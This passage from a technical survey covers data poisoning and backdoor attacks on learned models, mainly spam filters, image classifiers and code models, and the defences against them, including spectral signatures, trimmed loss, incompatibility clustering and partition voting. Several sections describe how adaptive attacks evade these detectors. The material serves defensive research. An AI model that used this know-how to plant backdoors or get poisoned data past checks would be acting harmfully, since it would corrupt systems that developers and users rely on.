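*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that poisoning a dataset effectively also makes the attack detectable. Its test compares two versions of a dataset. For each version, it computes a region that should contain a new example with, say, 95% probability. If the two versions are independent and the order of the examples in each carries no information, a new example shared by both should fall in both regions at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time. A lower rate is evidence that one version has been changed.

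The two results are about different problems. Esfandiari and colleagues consider only attacks that succeed in changing the model, whereas the secret list in Pichler and colleagues' proof need not affect the model. Esfandiari and colleagues also assume that the defender starts from a dataset that was clean at some point, and the guarantee they describe is that the test does better than guessing, possibly by a small margin. Their definition of a trigger attack covers changes to existing examples but not the addition of new ones, so it excludes the attacker in Manoj and Blum's model, who adds examples.

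Published detection rates can also make detectors look better than they are. Pichler and colleagues observe that nearly all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate reported for clean ones. A detector that flags everything would catch every attack in such an evaluation but be wrong half the time under the coin-flip test.

#### Testing the assumptions

If detection depends on assumptions about clean data, it helps to check whether the training set meets them. Goel, Klivans and colleagues do this for linear filters in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025). They assume that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and that a linear rule through the origin produces the labels. Each label may then flip with a probability that depends on the input but stays below some limit under 1/2.

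For Gaussian inputs, two linear filters disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The algorithm checks that this relation roughly holds between a candidate filter and every other filter. To do this quickly, it cuts the data into thin slices parallel to the candidate's boundary and compares simple averages in each slice with the values expected for Gaussian inputs. Checking the other filters one by one would take time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

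If the algorithm accepts the training set, it returns a filter with a guarantee that no linear filter does much better on data like the training set. The guarantee holds even if the assumptions are false. But that data includes any injected examples, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the filter ignores a trigger. If the algorithm rejects the set, one of the assumptions has failed, perhaps only because real inputs are rarely Gaussian.

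Checking the assumptions can even be harder than learning. If labels flip with probability 1/2, they are as random as coin tosses, so every filter is equally good and there is nothing to learn. Yet Goel and colleagues show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no algorithm can quickly certify that a training set's labels are that random.

### What a trusted sample buys

A mail provider doesn't know the exact distribution of clean email, but it can pay people to collect and check a sample, then compare the training set with this *reference sample*. If 0.5% of the training set is injected, the size of the sample the provider needs depends on how unusual the injected emails are.

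Suppose half of clean emails contain an exclamation mark, and the provider suspects that all injected emails do. If a share α of the training set is injected, the proportion with an exclamation mark rises from 50% to 50% + α/2. At α = 0.5%, the increase is a quarter of a percentage point. The provider raises the alarm if the proportion in the training set exceeds that in the reference sample by more than half of this increase. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages differ from their expected values, gives a sample size that keeps the probability of a wrong decision below 5%.

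If the suspicious property never occurs in clean mail, the comparison needs a much smaller reference sample. Suppose the provider sees an invisible character in 0.5% of the training emails and wants to know whether this rate is normal. If it were, a reference sample of 598 emails would contain at least one such character 95% of the time. A sample with none is therefore good evidence that the rate is not normal.

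| How common the property is in clean mail | Reference sample if 5% is injected | Reference sample if 0.5% is injected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of all emails | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| Never | 59 | 598 |

For the common property, the test needs a training set as large as the reference sample. If the injected share falls to a tenth of its previous value, the test needs a hundred times as many examples to detect the common property, but only ten times as many to detect the property absent from clean data. An attacker who can choose any trigger is therefore more likely to evade this test with one that occurs in ordinary mail. Similarly, pasted hats are harder to detect with this test than a patch of bright pixels, because hats appear in ordinary photographs.

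In both cases the provider already knew which property to check. It can also check a long list of properties at once, because the required sample grows much more slowly than the list. For a million properties as common as exclamation marks, it grows from 4.7 million to about 22 million emails. This is uniform convergence again, applied to tests instead of models. But the provider can detect the trigger this way only if it is on the list. A list of every property that black-and-white images could have would contain 2 to the power 10²³⁶ entries, and no sample is large enough to check them all.

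Pichler and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough reference sample, a detector that has never seen the attack can come arbitrarily close to matching one that knows it, if and only if the learner can learn from clean examples alone to recognise all the permitted attacks as foreign. Clean data can therefore replace knowledge of the particular attack, but only once the learner has narrowed down the kinds of attack to expect.

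Yang and colleagues' method worked with only 30 trusted images per class, but they tested it on particular attacks, whereas the table gives guarantees for comparing simple frequencies.

#### Where the reference sample comes from

A comparison can only show that the training set and the reference sample differ. If the provider collected the reference sample last year, a new shop that sends many newsletters could easily account for half a percent of this year's mail. The larger the samples, the more of these harmless differences the test will detect. The provider can reduce the problem by drawing both samples from the same senders over the same period, but then an attacker who can write to those senders' lists may get emails into the reference sample too. If both samples contain injected emails at the same rate, those emails create no difference for the test to detect. Pichler and colleagues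 rule this out by assuming that the attacker has no access to the clean examples.

Outsiders may be unable to obtain a reference. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) considers an authority that tests a provider's service against a pool of references the authority builds itself, but notes that this is impossible if the service depends on the provider's private data.

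### A few verified examples

In Kearns and Li's problem, one verified refund offer is enough to identify the true filter. If the learner can choose which email to have verified, it can simply pick a refund offer. If it has to verify emails at random, it needs 299 to have a 95% chance of finding one, because only 1% of clean emails are refund offers.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) extend the idea to training sets in which most of the data may be bad. No learner can then be sure of a single right answer, because the attacker can make up a whole dataset that looks as genuine as the real one. They ask instead for a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. They also study how a small verified sample can help the learner extract accurate information from the rest of the data.

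Choosing from a short list takes little data. Suppose the list contains ten filters. One makes no errors on clean mail, and each of the others misclassifies at least 5% of it. About a hundred verified emails are enough to eliminate the nine bad filters with 95% probability.

This doesn't work for backdoors. If the list contains (1, 0) and (1, 2) from the two-feature example, both pass every check on clean mail. To separate them, the learner needs a verified email on which they disagree, such as correctly labelled spam that contains the invisible character. Clean mail never includes such an email, so someone has to suspect the trigger and make one, or find one the attacker has sent.

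A defender who has caught many triggered inputs can work out the rule behind them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model learns the trigger rule only from the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, from the same distribution, can learn the rule by repeating the attacker's training procedure. The resulting model recognises triggers with the same error rates as the backdoored model, even if the rule depends on a secret key. Kaneko points out that this is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. It helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an attack.

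### Records of origin

The text of an injected email may contain no sign of where it came from. A record of origin can supply this information, and might include the account that submitted the email, the time of submission, and every change since.

A *cryptographic hash* makes such a record easier to check. It is a short string computed from a file's contents, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. If a publisher makes a dataset's hash public on the day of release, anyone who downloads the dataset later can recompute the hash and compare. Changing a single label produces a different hash. Unlike a statistical test, this comparison works for any fraction of poisoned data and any trigger, and it needs no assumptions about the distribution of clean data.

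But the comparison reveals only changes made after the publisher computed the hash. If an attacker injected emails the day before, the hash covers those emails too. Esfandiari and colleagues describe such an attack on Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of its contents for download. The attacker edits pages just before a snapshot, so that volunteers have no time to undo the changes. The snapshot then includes the corrupted pages, and downloaded copies still match its hash.

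Hashes are also sensitive to harmless changes. If a dataset consists of links to images on other people's websites, with a stored hash for each image, a site that compresses its images to save space causes as many mismatches as one that replaces them. A learner who discards every mismatch may lose a lot of good data.

A digital signature adds evidence of who released a file. Esfandiari and colleagues recommend signed and authenticated models as one protection against poisoned downloads but doubt that it is enough. A developer with legitimate access can sign poisoned data, and an attacker can steal credentials or imitate a trustworthy name. Some models also learn from the outputs of other models, so poison can enter a training set through a source that is authentic and correctly recorded.

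Most of a spam filter's training data come from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. The provider can record which account supplied each label, but can't tell from this record whether the account belongs to a spammer. Once there is other evidence against an account, the provider can use the record to remove everything that account submitted, including emails that no statistical test would have flagged.

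## Searching for injected examples under stated assumptions

A learner with no trusted data and no reliable records can still search the training set for injected examples, but it has to assume something about how they differ from clean ones. ERM uses only a model's average error, which leaves out most of the evidence that could help. The same training run also produces an internal description of each example and shows how early the model learned it. Retraining on parts of the set can also show which examples help a model predict which others.

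### Spectral signatures

Inside a neural network, each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and the last layer chooses a label from the list it receives. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that a network with a backdoor represents the trigger strongly, because the trigger alone is enough to settle the label. Injected examples should then lie far from the clean examples that share their label, even if the trigger is a single pixel. The method has six steps:

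1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. Take all the examples with one label, compute their representations R(x) and subtract the average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄)·v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have injected at most.
6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on what remains.

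For the two-feature spam filter, we can compute the scores directly from the features, without a network. The emails labelled "not spam" are 500 clean ones at (1, 0) and 50 injected ones at (−1, 1). They vary only along the line joining these two points, so v has the direction of that line. Each clean email scores 0.04 and each injected one scores 4.13, even though the backdoored filter (1, 2) has zero error on both groups.

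Real clean examples also differ from one another, which can hide the injected ones. Let ρ be the injected share of the examples with the target label, and let Δ be the gap between the average injected and the average clean representation. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ρ.

The gap adds ρ(1 − ρ)(Δ·u)² to the variance in the direction of a unit vector u, while the spread within the groups adds at most σ². So if the gap is large enough, the direction of greatest variance points roughly along Δ. Chebyshev's inequality limits how many members of each group can be far from their group's average in that direction, so a threshold on the score separates nearly all injected examples from nearly all clean ones.

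| Injected share of the target label (ρ) | Gap that guarantees separation, in multiples of σ |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 11 |
| 1% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 77 |

The condition depends on the share of injected examples, so adding clean mail makes the backdoor harder to find without weakening it. With ten times as much clean mail, the gap has to be about three times as large for the same guarantee. The number of injected examples also matters, because the learner has to estimate v from a finite sample. For representations of d numbers and n examples with the label, the guarantee requires on the order of d·log n injected examples, so it doesn't cover an attacker who needs only a few.

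Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They drew a pixel, an X or an L on 250 or 500 images of one class and added the altered images to the training set under another class's label. In the main results, before the removal step, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images. The method then removed every injected image in nine of the 16 attacks. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

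The weakest backdoor was the hardest to remove. Its trigger had worked on only 74% of images, and 57 of the 250 injected images survived the removal step. This fits the assumption, since a network that has only partly learned a trigger is likely to represent it less strongly. The method also failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels, where ordinary differences between photographs obscure a small mark. It still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one varied class.

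Most of the images the method removes are clean. With a limit of 250 injected images, it removes 375 from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean.

### Trimmed loss

The spectral signatures method needs a network that has already learned the trigger. *Trimmed-loss training* is meant to remove the injected examples before the network learns it. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) found that early in training, networks classify clean examples more accurately than corrupted ones. Their method trains a model, keeps the fixed fraction of examples with the lowest loss, retrains on those and repeats.

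Ideally, the learner would choose the model h and the set K of examples to keep at the same time, so as to minimise

Σ loss(h, x, y), summed over the examples (x, y) in K,

with the size of K fixed in advance. Solving this exactly is hard even for linear regression, so Shen and Sanghavi alternate between choosing K and choosing h. ERM is the special case in which K has to be the whole training set.

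For linear regression with corrupted outputs, each round provably at least halves the distance to the true weights, up to an error caused by noise. The share of clean examples must be large enough, and the learner must keep a smaller share than that. A linear model with many more examples than weights can't fit arbitrary outputs, so the corrupted examples keep a high loss and the learner can identify them. The theorem doesn't cover triggers, because it assumes that the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged.

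Trimming can't single out the injected examples once the model fits the whole training set. Suppose the learner in the two-feature example keeps 1,000 of the 1,050 emails. The true filter (1, 0) reaches zero error if the learner drops the 50 injected emails, but the backdoored filter (1, 2) reaches zero error whichever 50 it drops, so minimizing the trimmed error doesn't rule out the backdoor. Replacing the error count with the hinge loss doesn't help, because (1, 2) gives every email a score of at least 1 on the side of its label and therefore zero hinge loss. The trimmed loss is thus no more informative than the training error when the class has enough memorization capacity for the backdoor.

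Shen and Sanghavi deal with this by stopping early. On CIFAR-10, they injected marked images amounting to 5% of the target class, ran four short rounds of training and then one full round, and kept 98% of the examples. In the four attacks they report, the trigger's success rate fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. They write that performance was poor without early stopping. The order in which the network learned the images separated the injected ones from the rest, and the definition of ERM does not determine that order.

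### Incompatibility clustering

A learner can also avoid the problem of zero training error by testing a model on examples it did not train on. A separate clean test set doesn't reveal a backdoor, but the rest of the poisoned training set might, because it contains the other injected examples. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, assume that training on injected examples doesn't help a model with clean ones, and that training on clean examples doesn't help it with injected ones.

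They measure this with the *self-expansion error* of a set A. The learner trains on a random part of A, typically a quarter or a half, and measures the error on all of A. Write e(A) for the average error over many such random parts, and e(A | B) for the average error on A when the learner draws the random part from A and B together. B is *incompatible* with A if

e(A) ≤ e(A | B),

so that mixing in B doesn't help with A. If the learner trained on all of A instead, a neural network could memorise it and the measure would be useless.

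Jin and colleagues prove that if every set of clean examples is incompatible with every set of injected ones, in both directions, then the smallest set with the lowest self-expansion error is either entirely clean or entirely injected. If a mixed set consists of clean examples A and injected examples B, its error is a weighted average of e(A | B) and e(B | A), which is at least the same weighted average of e(A) and e(B). So either A or B alone does at least as well as the mixed set, and is smaller.

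Searching all subsets is impossible, so Jin and colleagues use an algorithm that approximates the best subset. It repeatedly trains on a random part of the current set and keeps the examples with the lowest loss, making the set a little smaller each time. When the set reaches the chosen size, the algorithm puts it aside and starts again on the remaining examples. This resembles trimmed-loss training, but the kept set shrinks gradually, which Jin and colleagues found crucial.

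The learner still has to decide which of the resulting groups are clean. It trains one model on each group. A model votes for another group if it predicts more than half of that group's labels correctly, and its vote counts in proportion to the size of its own group. The learner keeps the groups that receive more than half of all possible votes.

In the two-feature example, training on a group of clean emails that includes both legitimate mail and spam gives a filter whose shortest suitable weights are (1, 0), and it misclassifies every injected email. Training on only the 50 injected emails gives (−½, ½), which misclassifies every clean email. The two kinds of group therefore vote against each other, with 1,000 votes on the clean side and 50 on the injected side. The vote works only if most examples are clean and the incompatibility assumption holds.

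Jin and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. They counted a run as successful if, after the defence, the trigger changed the label of fewer than 1% of test images. The defence succeeded in 134 of 165 scenarios, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on GTSRB. It succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios when the attacker poisoned 5% of the source class, but in only 36 of 55 when the attacker poisoned 20%. In the 24 CIFAR-10 scenarios with a small patch, one source class and one target class, it succeeded 22 times. The three competing defences included spectral signatures and trimmed loss, and the best of the three succeeded in five of those 24 scenarios.

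They also tested the assumption directly. Adding injected images reduced overall accuracy on clean images for every attack they tested, but in a clean-label attack, accuracy on clean images of the attacked class rose, because the injected images were distorted but correctly labelled examples of that class. Khaddaj and colleagues warn that a suitable clean-label attack can violate the assumption altogether.

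### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and they assume that it is the strongest one. A *feature* here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square" or "contains cat ears", and its *support* is the set of training examples that have the property.

To define strength, imagine training many models on random subsets of the training set. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the average output on an example with the feature, over models whose training subset contained exactly k other examples with the feature and not the example itself. The output is the model's margin in favour of the recorded label. The strength of the feature at k is

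s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more training example with the feature. A picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed a lot, whereas another picture containing sky barely changes anything.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with a support of the same size. They justify this by the attacker's goal. With no injected examples, the trigger should have little effect on the model's output, so g starts low. If the attack works, g ends high, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and defenders would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

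This second argument is less convincing from the defender's side, because an attacker's trigger can work without being the best available. If cat ears are a stronger feature than a pasted hat, a search for the strongest feature removes cats with visible ears and leaves the images containing the hat.

#### Finding the feature without knowing it

The learner can't calculate s(k) directly, because it doesn't know which examples carry the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues first estimate how much every training example affects every other. For each example z, they fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output on z from the list of examples in its training subset:

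output on z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over all examples i in the subset.

The weight w(z, i) estimates how much including example i raises the output on z. With 50,000 training images, the weights form a table W with 2.5 billion entries.

The learner can then estimate the strength of any feature from the table. For each example z in the feature's support, it takes the average weight between z and the examples in the support and subtracts the average weight between z and all the others. The average of these differences over the support is the estimate. Training on one injected image helps a model classify another, because both teach it the trigger, so the weights between injected images should be high.

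To find the strongest feature with a support of p examples, the learner therefore looks for the p examples whose weights on one another have the largest sum, after correcting for examples that help with everything. This is a *maximum-sum submatrix* problem, because the learner keeps the same p rows and columns of the corrected table and adds up the remaining entries. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the solution is exactly the set of examples with the trigger if the strength assumption and the linear approximation both hold well enough.

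The exact problem is computationally hard in general, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. The learner therefore uses a greedy search. It starts with a random group of p examples and repeatedly makes the single swap that increases the sum most, until no swap increases it. Since the learner doesn't know p, the search tries several sizes, with 1,000 random starts for each. An example scores highly if it often ends up in the final group, and the learner removes the 10% of the training set with the highest scores.

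The regression takes the most computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each setting, most of them on random halves of CIFAR-10. If each model took a minute to train, one processor would need 69 days for a single training set.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

They compared the method with earlier defences in eight settings. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that the retrained network still labelled correctly. They put the trigger on all test images, including the tenth that already belong to the target class, so a perfect attack would leave accuracy at about 10%.

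| Setting | Injected labels | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2 | Wrong | 5% | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3 | Wrong | 1.5% | 49.6 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | Wrong | 5% | 10.7 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| 5 | Correct, images distorted | 1.5% | 75.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
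| 6 | Correct, images distorted | 5% | 41.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 7 | Correct, images not distorted | 5% | 71.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 8 | Correct, images not distorted | 10% | 52.1 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

In the first setting, the strongest-feature method raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9% to 85.1%, compared with 31.0% for spectral signatures. It was the only one of the three methods to reach 83% in every setting. Clean accuracy fell from about 87% to between 83% and 85%, partly because the method discards at least a tenth of the data.

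However, incompatibility clustering did slightly better in the first six settings and trains far fewer models. The extra computation helped only in the last two, where the injected images had correct labels and no distortion. In these cases, injected images can most easily help a model with clean ones, so it makes sense that incompatibility clustering struggled.

#### A setting where the assumption failed

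Khaddaj and colleagues checked whether estimated feature strength distinguished the injected images from the clean ones. They measured this by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen injected image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The AUROC was at least 97% in seven settings but only 60.9% in setting 2.

The trigger in that setting was highly effective, but its strength was essentially zero where they measured it. Adding more injected images to random halves of the training set made no difference to the output, presumably because the models had already learned the trigger as well as they could. The argument that g must rise steeply somewhere still holds, but here g rose at a smaller k than the random halves contained. When they trained on random subsets containing 30% of the training set, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. The table's result for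 setting 2 uses these smaller subsets.

A defender would have had trouble making the same correction. Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the failure because they knew which images they had injected. A defender, who wouldn't know this, could try several subset sizes, but would have to train another large collection of models for each and would still not know which result to trust.

### Attackers who know the defence

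An attacker who knows what a defence assumes can try to violate the assumption. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this on linear classifiers with attacks meant to raise overall test error. The existing attacks they tried were not designed to evade defences, and common filters stopped them. Attacks designed to evade the filters got past detectors based on training loss, singular vectors and distance to neighbouring examples. On an email dataset, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% despite the defences.

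Koh and colleagues found that injected examples need not look unusual individually if the attacker coordinates them, and need not have a high loss under the resulting model. They studied availability attacks, not backdoors, but their findings contradict two ideas behind the searches for injected examples.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed the same for backdoors and learned representations. The attacker controlled part of the training data but not the training process. They compared six existing attacks with adapted ones designed to reduce the separation between clean and injected images, usually injecting 150 images that carried the target label. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed 98% of these images in a standard patch attack but only 10% and 13% in two adapted attacks. After removal and retraining, the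 adapted triggers still worked on 93% and 62% of images.

SPECTRE, a later defence that uses a better statistical method but relies on the same separation, removed at least 96% of the injected images in each of the six existing attacks, but at most 7% in the adapted attacks.

The adapted attacks became much easier to detect when the attacker injected around 1,000 images instead of 150. Even with 150, a boundary drawn with knowledge of the true labels showed some remaining difference between the two groups. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only data can remove this difference completely. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that injecting fewer examples makes a backdoor harder to detect but easier to repair with a little trusted data.

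Injected examples can fail to separate from clean ones even when the attack was not designed to evade spectral signatures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test in which the target class had 800 images, 100 of them injected. The defence flagged 135 images, and a random selection of that size would have included about 17 injected ones. For most pairs of classes, it caught none, even though it was given the class to search. By its measure, the injected images were evidently more typical of the class than many clean ones.

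### False alarms on clean training sets

The spectral signatures method removes a preset number of examples from every class, even when there has been no attack. When Qi and colleagues ran it on a clean version of CIFAR-10, it discarded 15% of the images. Accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 90.9%, which may be an acceptable loss for the sake of safety, but the removal of those images was not evidence of an attack. SPECTRE discarded 1.5% of the clean set. Activation clustering, which looks for two separate groups in the representations, discarded none, but it missed every injected image in two of the six existing attacks.

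Most publications don't allow this comparison. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences and found that most don't discuss how the defence behaves on a clean model. Reporting has improved over the years, but it is often still vague. About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The omission matters because poisoned training sets are probably rare. If one set in a hundred is poisoned, and a detector flags 99% of poisoned sets and 5% of clean ones, then only one in six flagged sets is poisoned.

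### Repeating the tests elsewhere

Abad and colleagues also ran about 3,000 experiments with the default settings from each defence's published code. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, neither spectral signatures nor incompatibility clustering reliably removed the backdoor. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the trigger still worked on about 80% of images after either defence, averaged over several attacks and network designs. Incompatibility clustering failed even against a simple visible patch, which still worked 94% of the time on average. In some runs the defence didn't finish within ten hours.

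These figures don't fully settle how good the methods are. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably make several defences look worse than they are. A more basic problem for spectral signatures is that the separation theorem assumes the injected images are a minority of the target class, which is false at the higher poisoning rates. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the set and relabels everything to one target class injects as many images as the class has clean ones. At 5%, the injected images outnumber the clean ones five to one. At 0.5%, where the injected images would make up about a third of the class, the trigger still worked on 41% of images on average.

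The same experiments show that a defence can work well on one dataset and fail on another. Metasift, which tries to pick out clean examples before training, was the only defence that kept accuracy high and attack success near zero on ImageNet. With the same default settings on CIFAR-100, it reduced average clean accuracy to about 12%. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences in the papers they reviewed had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet.

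Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models of computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack configuration it tested worked 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training set poisoned. Under these attacks, ordinary evaluation could mislead developers into preferring the model trained on poisoned data.

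## Removing injected examples, or learning safely without finding them

Manoj and Blum prove that, under their assumptions, learning a safe model is hardly easier when the learner doesn't have to find the injected examples. In *filtering*, the learner deletes examples until the model with the lowest robust loss (its error under the worst permitted trigger) on the remaining ones is safe. In *robust learning*, the learner produces a safe model from the poisoned set by any method. A learner who can solve either problem can also solve the other.

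### From filtering to a safe model

Theorem 17 covers training sets in which at most a third of the examples are injected. The filtering method must keep all but a small share ε of the clean examples, and some model must have a robust loss of order ε on the filtered set. Given enough clean examples, the model with the lowest robust loss on the filtered set then also has a robust loss of order ε on new inputs.

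Even if ε is 10%, the largest value the theorem allows, and the method deletes none of the injected examples, clean examples still make up at least 64% of what remains. A model's robust loss on them is therefore at most about 1.6 times its robust loss on the whole remaining set. Deleting a share ε of the clean examples changes the robust loss on them by at most ε, and uniform convergence extends the result to new inputs.

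Some injected examples may therefore remain after filtering. This is safe only if the learner then minimises the robust loss, because ERM would fit those examples and could still learn the backdoor.

### From a safe model to filtering

Theorem 18 goes the other way, for a poisoned share α of up to a sixth. It starts from a robust learner that still works when a share 2α of its training set is injected, and uses it as follows:

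1. Find the model with the lowest robust loss on the whole training set. If that loss is already of order ε, return the set unchanged.
2. Otherwise, split the set at random into two halves.
3. Train the robust learner on each half.
4. Apply each model to the other half and mark every example whose recorded label it gets wrong.
5. Delete the marked examples and retrain on the rest by minimising the robust loss.

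Suppose a training set has 90,000 clean emails, half of them spam, and 10,000 injected spam emails labelled "not spam". The robust learner produces models with a robust loss of at most 1%. Each half of the training set contains about 45,000 clean emails, and the model trained on the other half misclassifies at most 1% of them, or about 450. Even if all of a model's errors fall on spam, the trigger works on at most 2% of spam, so at most 100 of the 5,000 injected emails in each half remain.

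| Emails | Before | Deleted | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 90,000 | At most 900 | At least 89,100 |
| Injected | 10,000 | At least 9,800 | At most 200 |

These figures are averages, and the proof allows for somewhat worse ones to cover unlucky draws. The true classifier's robust loss was 10% on the original set but is about 0.2% on the remaining emails, so retraining can find a safe model.

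The learner splits the set so that each model classifies only emails it has not trained on, which are a fair test of it. A random split may put more injected emails in one half than in the other, but the proof shows that the share in either half is unlikely to exceed 1.5 times the original. That limit is 15% here, and the learner can tolerate 20%. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two between the theorems to their analysis, so it may not reflect a real difference in difficulty.

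Ordinary ERM can't replace the robust learner in step 3. Each half contains thousands of injected emails, so ERM returns a backdoored model from both. Each model labels nearly every injected email in the other half "not spam", which is the label the attacker recorded. Step 4 then marks some clean emails and almost no injected ones. In the two-feature example, the procedure marks no emails with ERM, but with a learner that minimises the robust loss on each half, it marks all 50 injected emails and no clean ones.

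### Whether a safe learner has to identify the injected examples

Manoj and Blum conclude that filtering is statistically necessary and sufficient for learning a model that resists backdoors. "Necessary" means that anyone with a safe learner could also filter, not that a safe learner must filter along the way. In the example, the learner already has two models with a robust loss of at most 1% before deleting any emails. The proof guarantees only a bound of 6.5% for the model retrained at the end, so someone who wants only a safe model has no reason to continue past step 3.

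The equivalence also depends on the accept-or-reject algorithm's assumptions: a realizable problem, a known family of triggers and enough clean data for uniform convergence of the robust loss. It concerns how much data the learner needs, and extends to computing time only where the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently. Manoj and Blum write that perhaps the most important open question is to find problems where both filtering and adversarial training are efficient.

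When the models are less accurate, an example's deletion is only weak evidence that it was injected. Suppose 250 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were injected with wrong labels. Gao and colleagues trained networks against two kinds of change, and these networks misclassify 18% of clean images. Cross-checking with similar networks would delete about 9,000 clean images along with 244 of the injected ones.

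### Voting over separate parts

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains one model on each and returns the label with the most votes, so that the other models can outvote any that learn the backdoor. A hash function assigns each example to a part using only the example's own contents, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Adding or removing one example then changes only one part, and at most one vote.

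If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result stays the same for any

(n₁ − n₂)/2

changes to the training set, rounded down, where n₂ counts one vote more if the runner-up would win a tie. Suppose 36 of 51 models label an email "spam" and 15 label it "not spam". The gap is 21, so the certificate covers ten changes. Ten injected emails could turn at most ten votes, which would still leave 26 against 25. The learner can calculate this from the poisoned set. If at most ten emails are injected, the vote would also have been "spam" without them.

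The certificate requires only a limit on the number of changes, with no assumptions about the trigger, the clean data or the hypothesis class. ERM can train each model because the method relies on most parts containing no injected examples, whereas in the split-and-cross-check algorithm both halves contain injected examples.

The certificate guarantees that the attacker did not change the answer, which may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting protects against backdoors if the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data. Whether the trigger works without it depends on how ERM breaks ties. In the two-feature example, ERM with a preference for small weights returns (1, 0) from any clean part, so the vote blocks triggered spam as long as most parts are clean. Without that preference, ERM might return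 (1, 2) even from clean mail, and the certificate would then apply to a wrong answer.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image collections. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed training images at which half of the test images are still correctly labelled and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
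| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on so little data. The computation is modest, at about a minute and a half for each of the 50 CIFAR-10 models. Using more parts allows a larger gap in votes, but on the two harder datasets the models became so inaccurate that the certificates shrank.

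Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the backdoor attacks in the spectral-signature experiments injected 250 or 500. An attack that exceeds the certificate may still fail, but its failure is not guaranteed. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn from all the images without their labels, and the method can tolerate far more changes. With 1,000 parts, it tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 at an accuracy of 89%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general certificate by using each training example in several models.

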